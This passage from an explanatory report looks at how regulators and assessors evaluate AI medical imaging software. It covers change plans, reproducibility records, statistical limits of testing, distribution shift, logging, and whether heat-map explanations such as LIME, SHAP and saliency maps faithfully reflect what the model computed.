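The confidence interval for the first measure runs from 91.5% to 94.7%, so version 4.0 passes on every line and the maker can release it. But suppose that false alarms on portable machines rose from 10 in 100 to 30 in 100, while those on fixed machines fell from 90 in 900 to 81 in 900. Hospitals use portable machines for patients too ill to be moved, and these patients have pneumonia more often. The network may have learned to raise the score whenever it recognises a portable image, for example by the word "portable" at the edge. It would then find more pneumonias on these machines partly because it raises the score of every patient imaged on them, with or without pneumonia.

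A faithful heat map would have highlighted the word. A separate false-alarm limit for each type of machine would also have stopped the release and been easier to verify. The plan has neither this limit nor any test of the heat map, so the maker can follow it fully and still release a tool that is worse for some patients. When the FDA approves a plan, the choice of measures therefore deserves at least as much scrutiny as the pass marks.

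Under the AI Act, a "substantial modification" triggers a new conformity assessment. It is a change that the provider did not plan in the initial assessment and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. Article 43(4) expressly exempts planned changes to systems that continue to learn after sale. Version 4.0 does not continue to learn after sale, because the maker retrained it at the factory and froze it again, but it should also be exempt because the definition excludes planned changes. MDCG added that a planned change the notified body has already assessed should not count as a change to the certified device under the MDR either.

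| Change to the X-ray tool | United States | EU, once the high-risk duties apply |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining within the plan that meets every limit | No new submission | No substantial modification, if the initial assessment covered the plan |
| Retraining that misses a limit | No release under the plan | Outside the plan, so a new assessment if it affects compliance |
| Extension to children | New submission | Substantial modification, because the intended purpose changes |
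| Unplanned switch to another heat map method | New submission if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | Substantial modification if it affects compliance, for example with Article 13 |

An assessor would find the unplanned switch hardest to judge. Neither system has a standard measure of how faithful a heat map is, so it is difficult to show that a new method has made heat maps less faithful. European practice on change plans is also less developed. In 2025, MDCG expected future EU guidance to build on work by the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national authorities. The Commission also has to issue guidelines on substantial modification. In the July 2026 amendment, the European Parliament and Council called for guidelines by 1 August 2027 on how makers can fit the AI Act's duties into their existing risk and quality systems.

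### What makers of authorised devices have disclosed

The FDA publishes a list of AI devices it has authorised, with short summaries of the evidence. Windecker and colleagues (2025) examined 903 devices listed by August 2024. The summaries reported a clinical performance study for 505 of them (56%) and stated that there had been none for another 218 (24%). Of the 505 studies, 29% gave results or data by sex and 23% addressed age groups. Muralidharan and colleagues (2024) reviewed 692 devices authorised up to 2023 and found that only 3.6% of the summaries reported participants' race or ethnicity. A hospital with many elderly patients would often be unable to tell from the public record whether a device works as well for them as for younger ones.

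Companies may have given the FDA more information than the summaries show, so these figures measure disclosure better than testing. Recalls provide some evidence about the devices themselves. Lee and colleagues (2025) linked 60 of 950 authorised AI devices to 182 recalls, most often for diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and they were concentrated among devices without reported clinical validation. A study in real hospitals might have caught errors that appeared so quickly, though this does not prove that better studies would have prevented the recalls.

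These counts do not show whether anyone tested the devices' explanations. The closest public evidence probably comes from tests of devices that mark a location. OsteoDetect, which the FDA authorised through De Novo in 2018, looks for wrist fractures in X-rays and draws a box around them. Its maker, Imagen, tested how accurately the software found and located fractures in 1,000 images, using the judgement of three hand surgeons as the reference. The test is good evidence that the boxes are in the right place, but not that they faithfully reflect how the software reached its result.

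Imagen also had 24 clinicians read 200 cases with and without the software, and they did better with it. Because the study tested only the whole product, the improvement could have come from the box, from the alert that a fracture was present, or from both. Imagen would have needed a third set of readings, with the alert alone, to find out what the box contributed.

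## Repeatable accuracy and the records needed to reproduce it

Imagen's test of its wrist software on 1,000 images produced the kind of evidence assessors handle best, because someone else can run the same software on the same images and compare the figures. Accuracy is how closely a tool's output matches the truth, or the best available substitute, such as the verdict of three surgeons. A result is repeatable if the same team gets it again under the same conditions, and reproducible if another team also gets it using its own staff and computers.

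The share of right answers is a poor measure of accuracy. If 5% of patients have pneumonia, a tool that never reports pneumonia is right 95% of the time. Assessors of medical software therefore ask for sensitivity, the share of sick patients the tool flags, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears.

A trained model can be repeatable and wrong. Once the maker has frozen the X-ray network, it is a fixed calculation, so if it misses a faint pneumonia in an image, it will miss it every time it processes that image. A laboratory that runs the same 500 images ten times has good evidence of repeatability, but knows no more about accuracy than after the first run.

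### One prompt, several answers

The tool's written rationale is harder to repeat if a language model produces it. Such a model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software usually draws one at random. With the "temperature" setting at zero, the software always takes the most probable token. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain in *The Token Not Taken* that even a run with random draws is repeatable if the state of the random number generator, the model, the input and the numerical environment are fixed.

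Most of the difficulty in reproducing results comes from the numerical environment. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives a simple example. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracts 10^20, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it subtracts 10^20 from 10^20 first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1.

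The same request can produce different outputs mainly because the server groups requests from different users into batches, and the software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. The rationale for Mrs Smith's X-ray could therefore change because other hospitals were busy at the same moment. Another common explanation is that the many cores of a graphics processor (GPU) finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab found this mostly mistaken, since the same multiplication gave identical results when repeated 1,000 times on a GPU.

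Most of these differences are too small to matter, but if two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change which one the model writes, and every later token depends on that choice. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tested models on 12 combinations of hardware and batch size. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports that accuracy on a mathematics competition varied by up to 9%, even with random draws switched off. Rounding can also affect the pneumonia score. A change from 0.7999 to 0.8001 means nothing medically, but it would trigger immediate treatment under the hospital's policy.

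Engineers can remove the variation by making the software add numbers in the same order at every batch size. A forum summary of *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that 1,000 runs of one prompt gave 80 different answers with standard software and one answer with the fix, though the fix slowed one test from 26 seconds to 42. It works only within one type of GPU, but *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* presents a method that gives identical results across GPU types. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) concludes that exact reproducibility is an engineering problem rather than a fundamental limit.

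That seems right, so a provider that runs its own model can usually make it repeatable, though the model will then run somewhat more slowly. A provider that rents a model from a cloud company has less control. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) warns that cloud companies may replace a model with a new version under the same name.

### How much a test set can show

Suppose a laboratory runs the X-ray tool on 500 patients with pneumonia and the tool finds 450, a sensitivity of 0.90. Another 500 patients would give a slightly different figure. The standard error, which measures this variation, is

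√(0.90 × 0.10 / 500) = 0.0134

and the 95% interval extends 1.96 times as far in each direction, or about 2.6 percentage points. The true sensitivity is therefore probably between 87.4% and 92.6%. If the maker has declared 92%, the laboratory cannot refute the claim with this test. Halving the margin would take four times as many patients.

The margin is much wider for small groups. If 30 of the 500 patients had their X-rays taken on a portable machine, and the tool also found 90% of their pneumonias, the margin for them is about 11 points.

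If the tool makes no errors, this formula gives a margin of zero, which is wrong. The calculation for the driverless taxi's 3,000 encounters still works. It solves (1 − p)^n = 5% for the failure rate p, which gives a 95% upper limit of roughly 3/n after n independent trials without a failure.

An assessor can use this rule when a language model isn't exactly repeatable. If the tool writes 300 rationales for one X-ray and names the correct lung every time, it probably names the wrong lung less than 1% of the time for that image under those conditions. The result provides almost no information about other patients, because all 300 runs used the same X-ray.

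### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation authorities limit the most severe failures to about one in a billion flight hours. By the 3/n rule, a company would need about three billion failure-free hours to demonstrate this. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying continuously would take 342 years to accumulate those hours, and any significant change to the software would restart the count.

Butler and Finelli, both at NASA, examined the possible shortcuts in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). One is to extrapolate from past bug fixes. In an experiment they cite, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

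Another shortcut is to have several teams write the same program and let the versions vote. If three versions each fail once in 10,000 hours, and their failures are independent, two will fail together about three times in 100 million hours. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Neural networks trained on the same images may well share errors too, so agreement among three networks about an X-ray is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent opinions.

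Butler and Finelli allow an exception for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. If a system handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing would take an expected 1.32 years. The X-ray tool can process stored images much faster than patients arrive, but it doesn't fit this exception because someone also has to establish whether each answer is right, and radiologists can't label a billion X-rays.

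The numbers are smaller for cars, but still large. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, used the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. That would take 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, about 12.5 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same fleet.

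Waymo, the largest American operator of driverless taxis, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. It reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, about 3 instead of 58. An independent study of roughly 50 million miles found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). This is strong evidence on injuries, but Waymo acknowledges that it has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths alone.

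Waymo also gathered these miles while carrying passengers, so the miles could not have informed the original decision to let the cars drive alone. The total covers many software releases, and the newest accounts for only part of the distance. Waymo relies on tests of each release and a safety case to decide whether to deploy it.

Regulators have responded by asking for other kinds of evidence. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes the aviation standard DO-178C, which gives no guidance on predicting software reliability from development data because the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". Aviation authorities instead examine how the company developed the software. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, recommends statistical testing but notes how hard it is to demonstrate extremely low failure rates that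 way. Vehicle authorities combine tests with a safety case and monitoring on the road, which is close to the adaptive regulation that Kalra and Paddock called for. Regulators of diagnostic software have an easier task because the error rates are often several percent, which a few thousand patients are enough to measure.

These responses are sensible, but nobody has shown by experiment that software developed to level A fails less than once in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli thought the only options were to accept a less demanding target that tests can confirm or to give up on experimental proof, and they found neither very appealing.

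### What a proof can cover

Formal verification can prove how a model behaves for every input in a range, without testing samples. Suppose a tiny network takes the brightness x of one patch of an image, computes h = max(0, 2x − 1), and returns the score 0.9 − h. If x is between 0.4 and 0.6, then h is between 0 and 0.2, so the score must be between 0.7 and 0.9.

In a large network, these bounds become looser with each layer until they are useless. The verification software can tighten them by splitting the problem into two cases for each unit, one where it outputs zero and one where it doesn't. But each of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks has 300 such units, which gives 2^300 combinations, or about 2 × 10^90. The software has to rule out most of them in large groups, and some of the early proofs took hours.

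Verification tools have since answered narrower questions about much larger networks. Since 2022, the annual competition VNN-COMP has included an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The tools try to determine whether slightly altering one picture, anywhere from a single pixel to the whole image, can change the classifier's answer, and they have settled some of these cases. A similar proof for the X-ray tool might establish that no tiny change in brightness would bring Mrs Smith's score below 0.8, but not that she has pneumonia or that the score is stable for the next patient. The practical limit on verification therefore depends on the range of inputs as well as the size of the network.

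Many proofs also assume exact arithmetic, although the product rounds its numbers. Jia and Rinard showed in 2020 that rounding errors could cause networks that verification software had declared robust to give wrong answers. An assessor should therefore ask whether a proof covers the arithmetic of the software and hardware the hospital will use.

### When the patients or the equipment change

Test statistics apply only if the cases in use resemble those in the test. A difference between them is called distribution shift, and it can be as simple as a change in how common the disease is. Suppose the X-ray tool has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%. On a ward where 300 of 1,000 patients have pneumonia, it flags 270 of them and 70 healthy patients, so 79% of its alarms are right. In a screening programme where 20 of 1,000 people have pneumonia, the same model, with the same sensitivity and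 specificity, flags 18 of them and 98 healthy people, so only 16% of its alarms are right.

Sensitivity and specificity can also fall. Zech and colleagues (2018) trained a network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from two American hospital systems, the National Institutes of Health and Mount Sinai. They measured its performance by the probability that it gave a patient with pneumonia a higher score than one without, where 0.5 is no better than chance. This probability was 0.931 on new images from the same two systems, but 0.815 on images from Indiana University.

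Part of the reason was that about 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from the National Institutes of Health. A rule based only on where the X-ray came from would have scored 0.861 on the combined test. Networks could identify the hospital system from the image almost perfectly, so some of their apparent skill at finding pneumonia probably came from recognising hospitals, which did not help with the Indiana images.

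Such falls are common. Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022) reviewed 86 deep learning algorithms for radiology and found that 81% did worse on outside data, with 24% losing at least 0.10 on this kind of measure. Kamran and colleagues (2024) examined a widely used model from the software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The model scored 0.87 when they counted its predictions throughout a hospital stay, 0.62 when they counted only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 when they counted only those made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. The high score therefore came largely from predictions made when doctors already suspected an infection, and an assessor who saw only that score would have overestimated how much warning the model gives.

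Waymo's evidence has similar limits. Its published comparison covers ordinary streets, but not freeways, in five urban areas with little snow. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that the cars use only roads the company has mapped in advance. The figures cannot show how safely the cars would drive through a snowstorm in Chicago.

Hospital equipment can change without anyone there thinking of it as a change to the AI. For example, a new scanner may sharpen edges differently. *Assessing High-Risk Systems* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) includes drift detection, which monitors changes in the incoming data, among its proposed checks for the AI Act. A monitor that compares this month's X-rays with the test images could detect the change in scanner. But the hospital would still need to compare the tool's scores with confirmed diagnoses to find out whether accuracy has fallen.

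### What an outsider needs to rerun a test

If the maker of the X-ray tool reports a sensitivity of 92%, an outside team can reproduce the figure only if the maker has kept the following:

- **Model version.** The team needs the exact weights and a digital fingerprint of the file, because a label such as "version 3.1" does not guarantee that two files are the same.
- **Data version.** This means the list of test images, the diagnosis attached to each one, and any images the maker excluded. Removing 20 blurred X-rays can raise the result.
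- **Preprocessing.** The maker may crop each image, shrink it and adjust its contrast before the network receives it. A different method of shrinking changes nearly every pixel.
- **Settings.** These include the score that counts as positive, the numerical precision, and the software and hardware. For the language model, they also include the prompt, the temperature, the state of the random number generator and the batch size.
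- **Logs.** With the output for each image, the team can find the cases on which two runs differ. Totals alone can hide differences that cancel out.
- **Change history.** The record should show what changed between versions, who approved it and which tests they repeated, including for updates under a change plan agreed with a regulator.

More records are needed if the system looks things up. Hydari and Iqbal recommend saving or replaying what a model retrieved and the answers it received from other software. If the language model reads Mrs Smith's medical record before writing the rationale, the hospital has to preserve the version it read, because a nurse may add to the record later.

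A successful rerun shows that the maker calculated its figure correctly, but not that the diagnoses in the test set were right. If a radiologist labelled 30 healthy patients as having pneumonia, both teams will get the same wrong sensitivity.

### Flight recorders, car recorders and AI logs

Test records support a claim about average performance, but investigating a single event requires records from the system in use. The AI Act's logging requirement is less specific than older rules for aircraft and cars.

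| | Flight data recorder | Event data recorder in a car | Logs under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | A fixed list, with 88 parameters for newer US airliners | A fixed list, including speed and braking | Events relevant to risk and monitoring, with a fixed minimum only for remote biometric identification |
| Timing | Continuous during flight | The seconds around a crash | Automatic, over the system's lifetime |
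| Retention | At least the last 25 hours of operation | Data from a serious crash stay in the device | At least six months, unless other law says otherwise |
| Protection | Against impact, fire and water | Against an ordinary crash | No specific rule on tampering in Article 12 |

An air accident investigator knows in advance which measurements to look for, but an assessor of two X-ray tools may find that one keeps every image and heat map while the other keeps only scores and error messages. Both makers could argue that their logs serve the purposes in Article 12. For aircraft, EASA's recording objective goes further than the Act by requiring enough data to reconstruct the inputs and outputs.

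Six months is also short for a hospital, since a patient may complain years later. Medical record laws may require longer storage of the X-ray, but not necessarily of the model version or the heat map. Buscemi and colleagues include tamper-evident logs among their checks, in which any later alteration leaves a trace. Such traces matter because the company or hospital that holds the logs may be at fault.

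Car recorders show the limits of even a well-defined list. A standard event recorder can establish that a car was travelling at 50 km/h and braked one second before impact, but it doesn't record whether a neural network had detected a pedestrian. A separate recorder, required for some automated cars under UN Regulation No. 157, logs when the automated driving system was switched on and when it signalled the driver to take over. That log helps establish whether the driver or the system was in control, but not why the system drove as it did.

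### A disputed X-ray reading

Suppose Mrs Smith has a severe allergic reaction to the antibiotics. She files a complaint after a specialist finds that the cloudy area on her X-ray was fluid from heart failure, not pneumonia. If the hospital kept good records, an investigator can retrieve the original image and confirm that it was hers. The log shows that version 3.1 returned a score of 0.83 at 8:14, along with the heat map and the rationale. It also shows that the doctor opened the result at 8:16 and ordered the antibiotics a minute later.

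The investigator can use these records to check whether the maker tested version 3.1 for patients like Mrs Smith and for that type of scanner. If running the stored model on the stored image again gives 0.83, a temporary software fault is an unlikely explanation for the score. If the order for antibiotics had gone out at 8:12, the doctor could not have relied on the score. The log can also show that the heat map was on the screen, but not that the doctor looked at it or believed it.

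The log does not show why the score was high. The network may have responded to the cloudy area, which pneumonia and heart failure can both cause, or to the word "portable" at the edge of the image. The stored heat map and rationale record what the tool displayed, so they can't show which one it was. An investigator with access to the model could cover the cloudy area and run the image again. If the score fell to 0.30, that would suggest the area mattered, although the result might also depend on what the investigator used to cover it.

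## Whether a post-hoc explanation reflects what the model computed

Some explanation methods automatically cover parts of an image and rerun the model thousands of times, as an investigator might do once by hand with the cloudy area on Mrs Smith's X-ray. Other methods, including many that draw heat maps, use calculus instead. These methods define a pixel's contribution to the score in different ways, so an assessor checking whether a heat map is faithful first needs to find out how the software computes it.

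### How LIME, saliency maps and SHAP work

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, a method that needs no access to the inside of the model. On Mrs Smith's X-ray it would work like this:

1. The software divides the image into patches of similar pixels, perhaps 50 of them.
2. It makes several thousand copies and greys out a random selection of patches in each.
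3. It runs the model on every copy and records the scores.
4. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the more the copy resembles the original.
5. It fits a simple formula that predicts the score by adding up one number for each visible patch. The formula may use only a few patches, say ten, so that a person can take it in.

In the last step, the software chooses the numbers that minimise the sum, over all copies, of

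weight × (model's score − formula's prediction)²

If the patch with the cloudy area has a weight of 0.30, the formula predicts a score 0.30 higher when that patch is visible. The heat map shows the formula's weights, so it is faithful to the model only as far as the formula fits the model. The software can measure this fit on the same copies, and an assessor can ask for the result. Ribeiro and colleagues also note that no such formula could explain a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", because the tint covers the whole image and no particular patch is responsible for the label.

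The original saliency maps, from *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), use the gradient, which measures how fast the score changes as a pixel gets slightly brighter. If brightening a pixel by 0.01 raises the score by 0.002, its gradient is 0.2. *Grad-CAM* (2016), a common variant, uses gradients at a late layer of the network, where each unit responds to a whole region, so its map is coarser.

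Gradients can miss an obvious cause. Suppose a model's score is twice the brightness of one pixel, up to a maximum of 1, and the pixel is fully bright. Brightness is the only reason for the score, but the gradient is zero because the score has already reached its maximum. Integrated Gradients can avoid this by starting from a baseline image, changing it gradually into the real one and adding up the gradients along the way. The result depends on which baseline someone chooses. If the baseline is black, the pixel gets an attribution of 1. If it is mid-grey, the pixel gets 0 because the score is at its maximum from the start.

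SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The features are the players, and the payoff is the difference between this output and the average output. The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. Here n is the total number of features, |S| is the number in S, and v(S) is the expected output when only the features in S are known. The software reveals the features one at a time, measures how much the expected output changes when it reveals feature i, and averages this change over every possible order. With 50 patches there are 2^50 sets, or about 10^15, so in practice the software uses a sample.

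Lundberg and Lee proved that only one way of dividing the payoff has three desirable properties. The attributions add up to the payoff, absent features get nothing, and a feature's attribution does not fall if the model changes so that the feature matters more. The proof does not settle what the attributions should be, because it takes v(S) as given, and a model that needs all its inputs does not determine v(S) when some are missing.

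### Two correct answers for one model

A model with two inputs, x1 and x2, shows the difficulty. Its output is x1. In the data, x2 always equals x1, and both are 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. We want to explain the output for the input (1,1).

The software computes marginal Shapley values by filling in a missing feature with values from the whole dataset, regardless of the known features. For conditional Shapley values, it uses only values that fit the known features.

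| Known features | Expected output, marginal | Expected output, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x1 = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x2 = 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The conditional and marginal versions differ only in the third row. Because x1 and x2 are copies, x1 must be 1 when x2 is 1. Only the conditional version uses this fact.

With two features, each of the two possible orders has a weight of 1/2. The marginal values are

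φ₁ = ½ (1 − ½) + ½ (1 − ½) = ½
φ₂ = ½ (½ − ½) + ½ (1 − 1) = 0

and the conditional values are

φ₁ = ½ (1 − ½) + ½ (1 − 1) = ¼
φ₂ = ½ (1 − ½) + ½ (1 − 1) = ¼

Both pairs follow the Shapley formula correctly and add up to 1/2, the difference between the output of 1 and the average of 1/2. An assessor cannot determine which attribution is correct until someone chooses a definition.

In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) used this model to argue for the marginal version. They pointed out that a program's inputs cause its output, so one should ask what happens when one input changes and the others stay the same. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) found the same problem in a model that predicts diabetes progression. The model did not use seven of its ten features, yet the conditional version assigned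 some credit to all seven.

The marginal version also has a weakness, because it runs the model on combinations that never occur, such as x1 = 1 with x2 = 0, and a complex model may behave strangely on them. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) concludes that both choices cause serious problems. Crediting an unused feature can be useful. If x1 were an applicant's postcode and x2 their ethnicity, someone investigating discrimination would want to know that the output follows ethnicity, even though the model doesn't use it. But (1/2, 0) is clearly the better answer to the narrower question of what the model used.

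In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of attribution methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude that every method relies on assumptions, and that which of two explanations is correct usually depends on which assumptions one prefers. They propose a ten-item checklist for reporting these assumptions, including the baseline and the treatment of missing features. If the maker of the X-ray tool reported them in its technical documentation, an assessor could at least check that the software computes what the documentation describes.

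Auditors can easily overlook these choices. Damen, Wiersma and colleagues tell internal auditors in *Explainable AI for EU AI Act compliance audits* that SHAP does not assume that features are independent. This is true of Lundberg and Lee's definition, which is conditional, but the shortcut they describe for computing it does assume independence and so produces marginal values.

Copied features can also make a faithful explanation change when the provider retrains the model. One training run might produce a model that uses x1 and the next an equally accurate model that uses x2. A faithful ranking would put x1 first for one model and x2 first for the other, so it would not be stable. A stable ranking would be wrong about one of the models unless it left the two features unranked. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking can be faithful, stable and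 complete when features are closely correlated, as neighbouring pixels in an X-ray usually are. An assessor who sees the heat map change after an update therefore cannot conclude that either map is wrong.

### Five tests of a heat map

Once the provider has stated its definition, an assessor can test the heat map in several ways.

| Test | On the X-ray tool | What passing shows | What passing leaves open |
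|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat with another seed | Make the LIME map of one X-ray 20 times with different random numbers | The map is not an accident of sampling | Whether the map describes the model |
| Randomise the weights | Compare maps from the trained model with maps from a model with random weights | The map depends on what the model learned | Whether it depends on it in the right way |
| Delete the top-ranked features | Cover the patches ranked highest, then cover random patches, and compare the scores | The score depends more on the highlighted patches, given this kind of cover | Whether another kind of cover would give the same result |
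| Compare methods | Explain the same score with LIME, SHAP and gradients | The map does not hinge on the choice of method | Whether the methods share an error |
| Plant a known cause | Train a copy of the model on images where a stamped letter gives away the diagnosis | The method can find a cause of that kind | Whether it would find a subtler cause in the real product |

The easiest test is to repeat the explanation and see whether it changes. This makes sense for LIME, which covers patches at random and so can give different results each time. Ribeiro and colleagues thought their method fairly robust to this noise, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) reports sources of uncertainty in it "that should not be overlooked". A plain gradient map uses no random numbers, so it always passes this test, even if it is a poor explanation.

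The best-known results on random weights are from Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the weights of image networks with random values, layer by layer, starting at the output. Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed, but maps from two other popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, stayed the same even after the network had lost everything it had learned. These maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines and needs no training. People had presumably found them convincing because a person looking for a bird would also look at its outline.

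In the maps from Integrated Gradients, the bird remained visible after the weights in several layers were randomized, but the correlation of their signed values with the original ones fell to about zero. An assessor should therefore compare maps numerically, because maps that look alike can have very different values. Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. If a heat map stays the same after the model is retrained on shuffled diagnoses, it cannot explain how the model connects an image with a diagnosis.

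*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later showed that the test's results depend on the task. When each image contained two objects and only one of them determined the label, Guided Backpropagation passed as well. A failure may therefore be due to the test images as much as the method. Passing is also weak evidence that a method explains what the model computed, since software that turned the weights into random colours would pass too.

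Deletion comes closer to what people mean by faithfulness, but the assessor has to choose what replaces the deleted patch. On a chest X-ray, healthy lung is dark and pneumonia is pale. Covering the pale area with black makes the lung look healthier there, and the score might fall from 0.83 to 0.25, while covering it with white might raise the score. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the ranking of explanation methods on deletion tests is highly sensitive to the replacement. An assessor should choose several replacements before seeing any results, and trust a heat map only if it does well with most of them.

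Covering an area can also understate its influence when the evidence is redundant. If Mrs Smith had two cloudy areas and either was enough for a high score, covering one would barely change the score, even though the model responds to both.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) sets two conditions for an attribution to reflect what the model computed. The attribution must predict, within a stated tolerance, what happens when someone intervenes on the input, and the interventions must be of a kind used in the model's training. Gradient methods fail the first condition because they measure the effects of tiny changes, while people want to know about whole patches or words. Methods that cover parts of the input fail the second unless the developers trained the model on partly covered inputs. The definition is useful for certification because the provider must state a tolerance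 and a set of interventions, and an assessor can check both.

### When methods disagree

Comparing explanation methods seems to offer a way to check one against another. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) applied six methods to models trained on four data sets and measured agreement in several ways. Suppose two methods each list five top features and have four in common, but only one of the four is in the same position on both lists. Their feature agreement is 4/5 and their rank agreement is 1/5.

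For a model that sorts news articles by topic, most pairs of explanation methods had a rank agreement below 0.1 on the top 11 words. For photographs, agreement depended on whether the methods scored patches or single pixels. LIME and a version of SHAP, which both scored patches, had a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement. Integrated Gradients and another gradient method, which both scored single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

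The high figure could reflect a shared error. LIME and that version of SHAP both cover patches and measure how the score changes, so if the model reacts oddly to covered patches, both will be misled in much the same way. The low figure does not prove that either gradient method is wrong, because the two may measure different things, as the two Shapley versions do.

Krishna and colleagues also interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often encountered such disagreements in their work. In a separate study, they showed people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which one they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, participants used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know what to do. A provider's engineers may have the same difficulty when they choose which heat map to show doctors.

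### Tests with a known cause

Planting a cause removes much of this uncertainty, because the assessor knows what the right map looks like. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* did this with the two-object images. One network learned to name the digit in each image and another to name the shape, and the maps highlighted the right object for each network. To do the same for the X-ray tool, the assessor would also have to confirm that the retrained copy uses the stamped letter, by removing the letter and checking that the score falls. However, a stamped letter is easy for a map to highlight, whereas doctors see explanations of the real product, which may rely on a faint difference in texture spread over half the image.

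*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) is a benchmark that compares SHAP's attributions with causal effects measured in a trained language model, rather than effects planted by researchers. The researchers strengthened or weakened each of 116 features, which are patterns of internal activity, and measured the effect. SHAP's estimates of importance had a correlation of about 0.26 with the measured effects. The paper calls this moderate, which seems generous. On direction, meaning whether a feature pushed the output up or down, the correlation was −0.05, no better than chance. The weights of a simple linear model did better on direction, with a correlation of 0.41.

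SHAP might do better on the X-ray tool, which is a different kind of model. But the difference between importance and direction would matter in a hospital, because a heat map could correctly show that the lower right lung influenced the score while being wrong about whether it raised or lowered it.

Sarpong and Commey note that evaluations on the same benchmarks have reached incompatible conclusions about which explanation method is most faithful.

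### What the impossibility theorem proves

One might hope that a better method will eventually pass every test. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that for a large family of methods, some questions will remain out of reach. The questions are about what the model would do if an input changed a little, for example whether brightening a patch would raise the score. The theorem has five premises:

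1. **Completeness.** The attributions of all features add up to the difference between the output and the average output on a baseline.
2. **Linearity.** If the model merely adds up separate effects of its features, each feature gets the attribution it would get on its own.
3. **A distant baseline.** At least part of the baseline is outside the small range of changes that the user is asking about. A black image usually is.
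4. **A rich class of models.** Whatever the model does within that range, the class includes models that do the same there and follow different simple curves elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.
5. **No other evidence.** The user draws the conclusion from the attribution alone.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy the first two premises. So for any two ways the model might behave near the input, no rule for reading the attribution is guaranteed to tell them apart better than a coin toss. In the worst case, the rule's sensitivity and specificity add up to at most 100%, the same total a coin toss achieves with 50% on each.

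The idea behind the proof is quite simple. Suppose a model has a single input, the brightness of one patch. The actual brightness is 0.6 and the baseline is black, or 0. Here are three possible models:

| Model | Score at 0 | Score at 0.6 | Attribution | Score at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Peaks at 0.5, then falls | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Levels off at 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

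Completeness forces the attribution to be 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50 in every row. This is the total change in the score as the patch goes from black to 0.6, so a user who sees it cannot tell whether brightening the patch slightly more would raise the score, lower it or leave it unchanged.

The theorem covers the worst case, so explanation methods may do better on real models. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight data sets. They used the methods to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME, which the theorem does not cover, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method performed at about chance on images.

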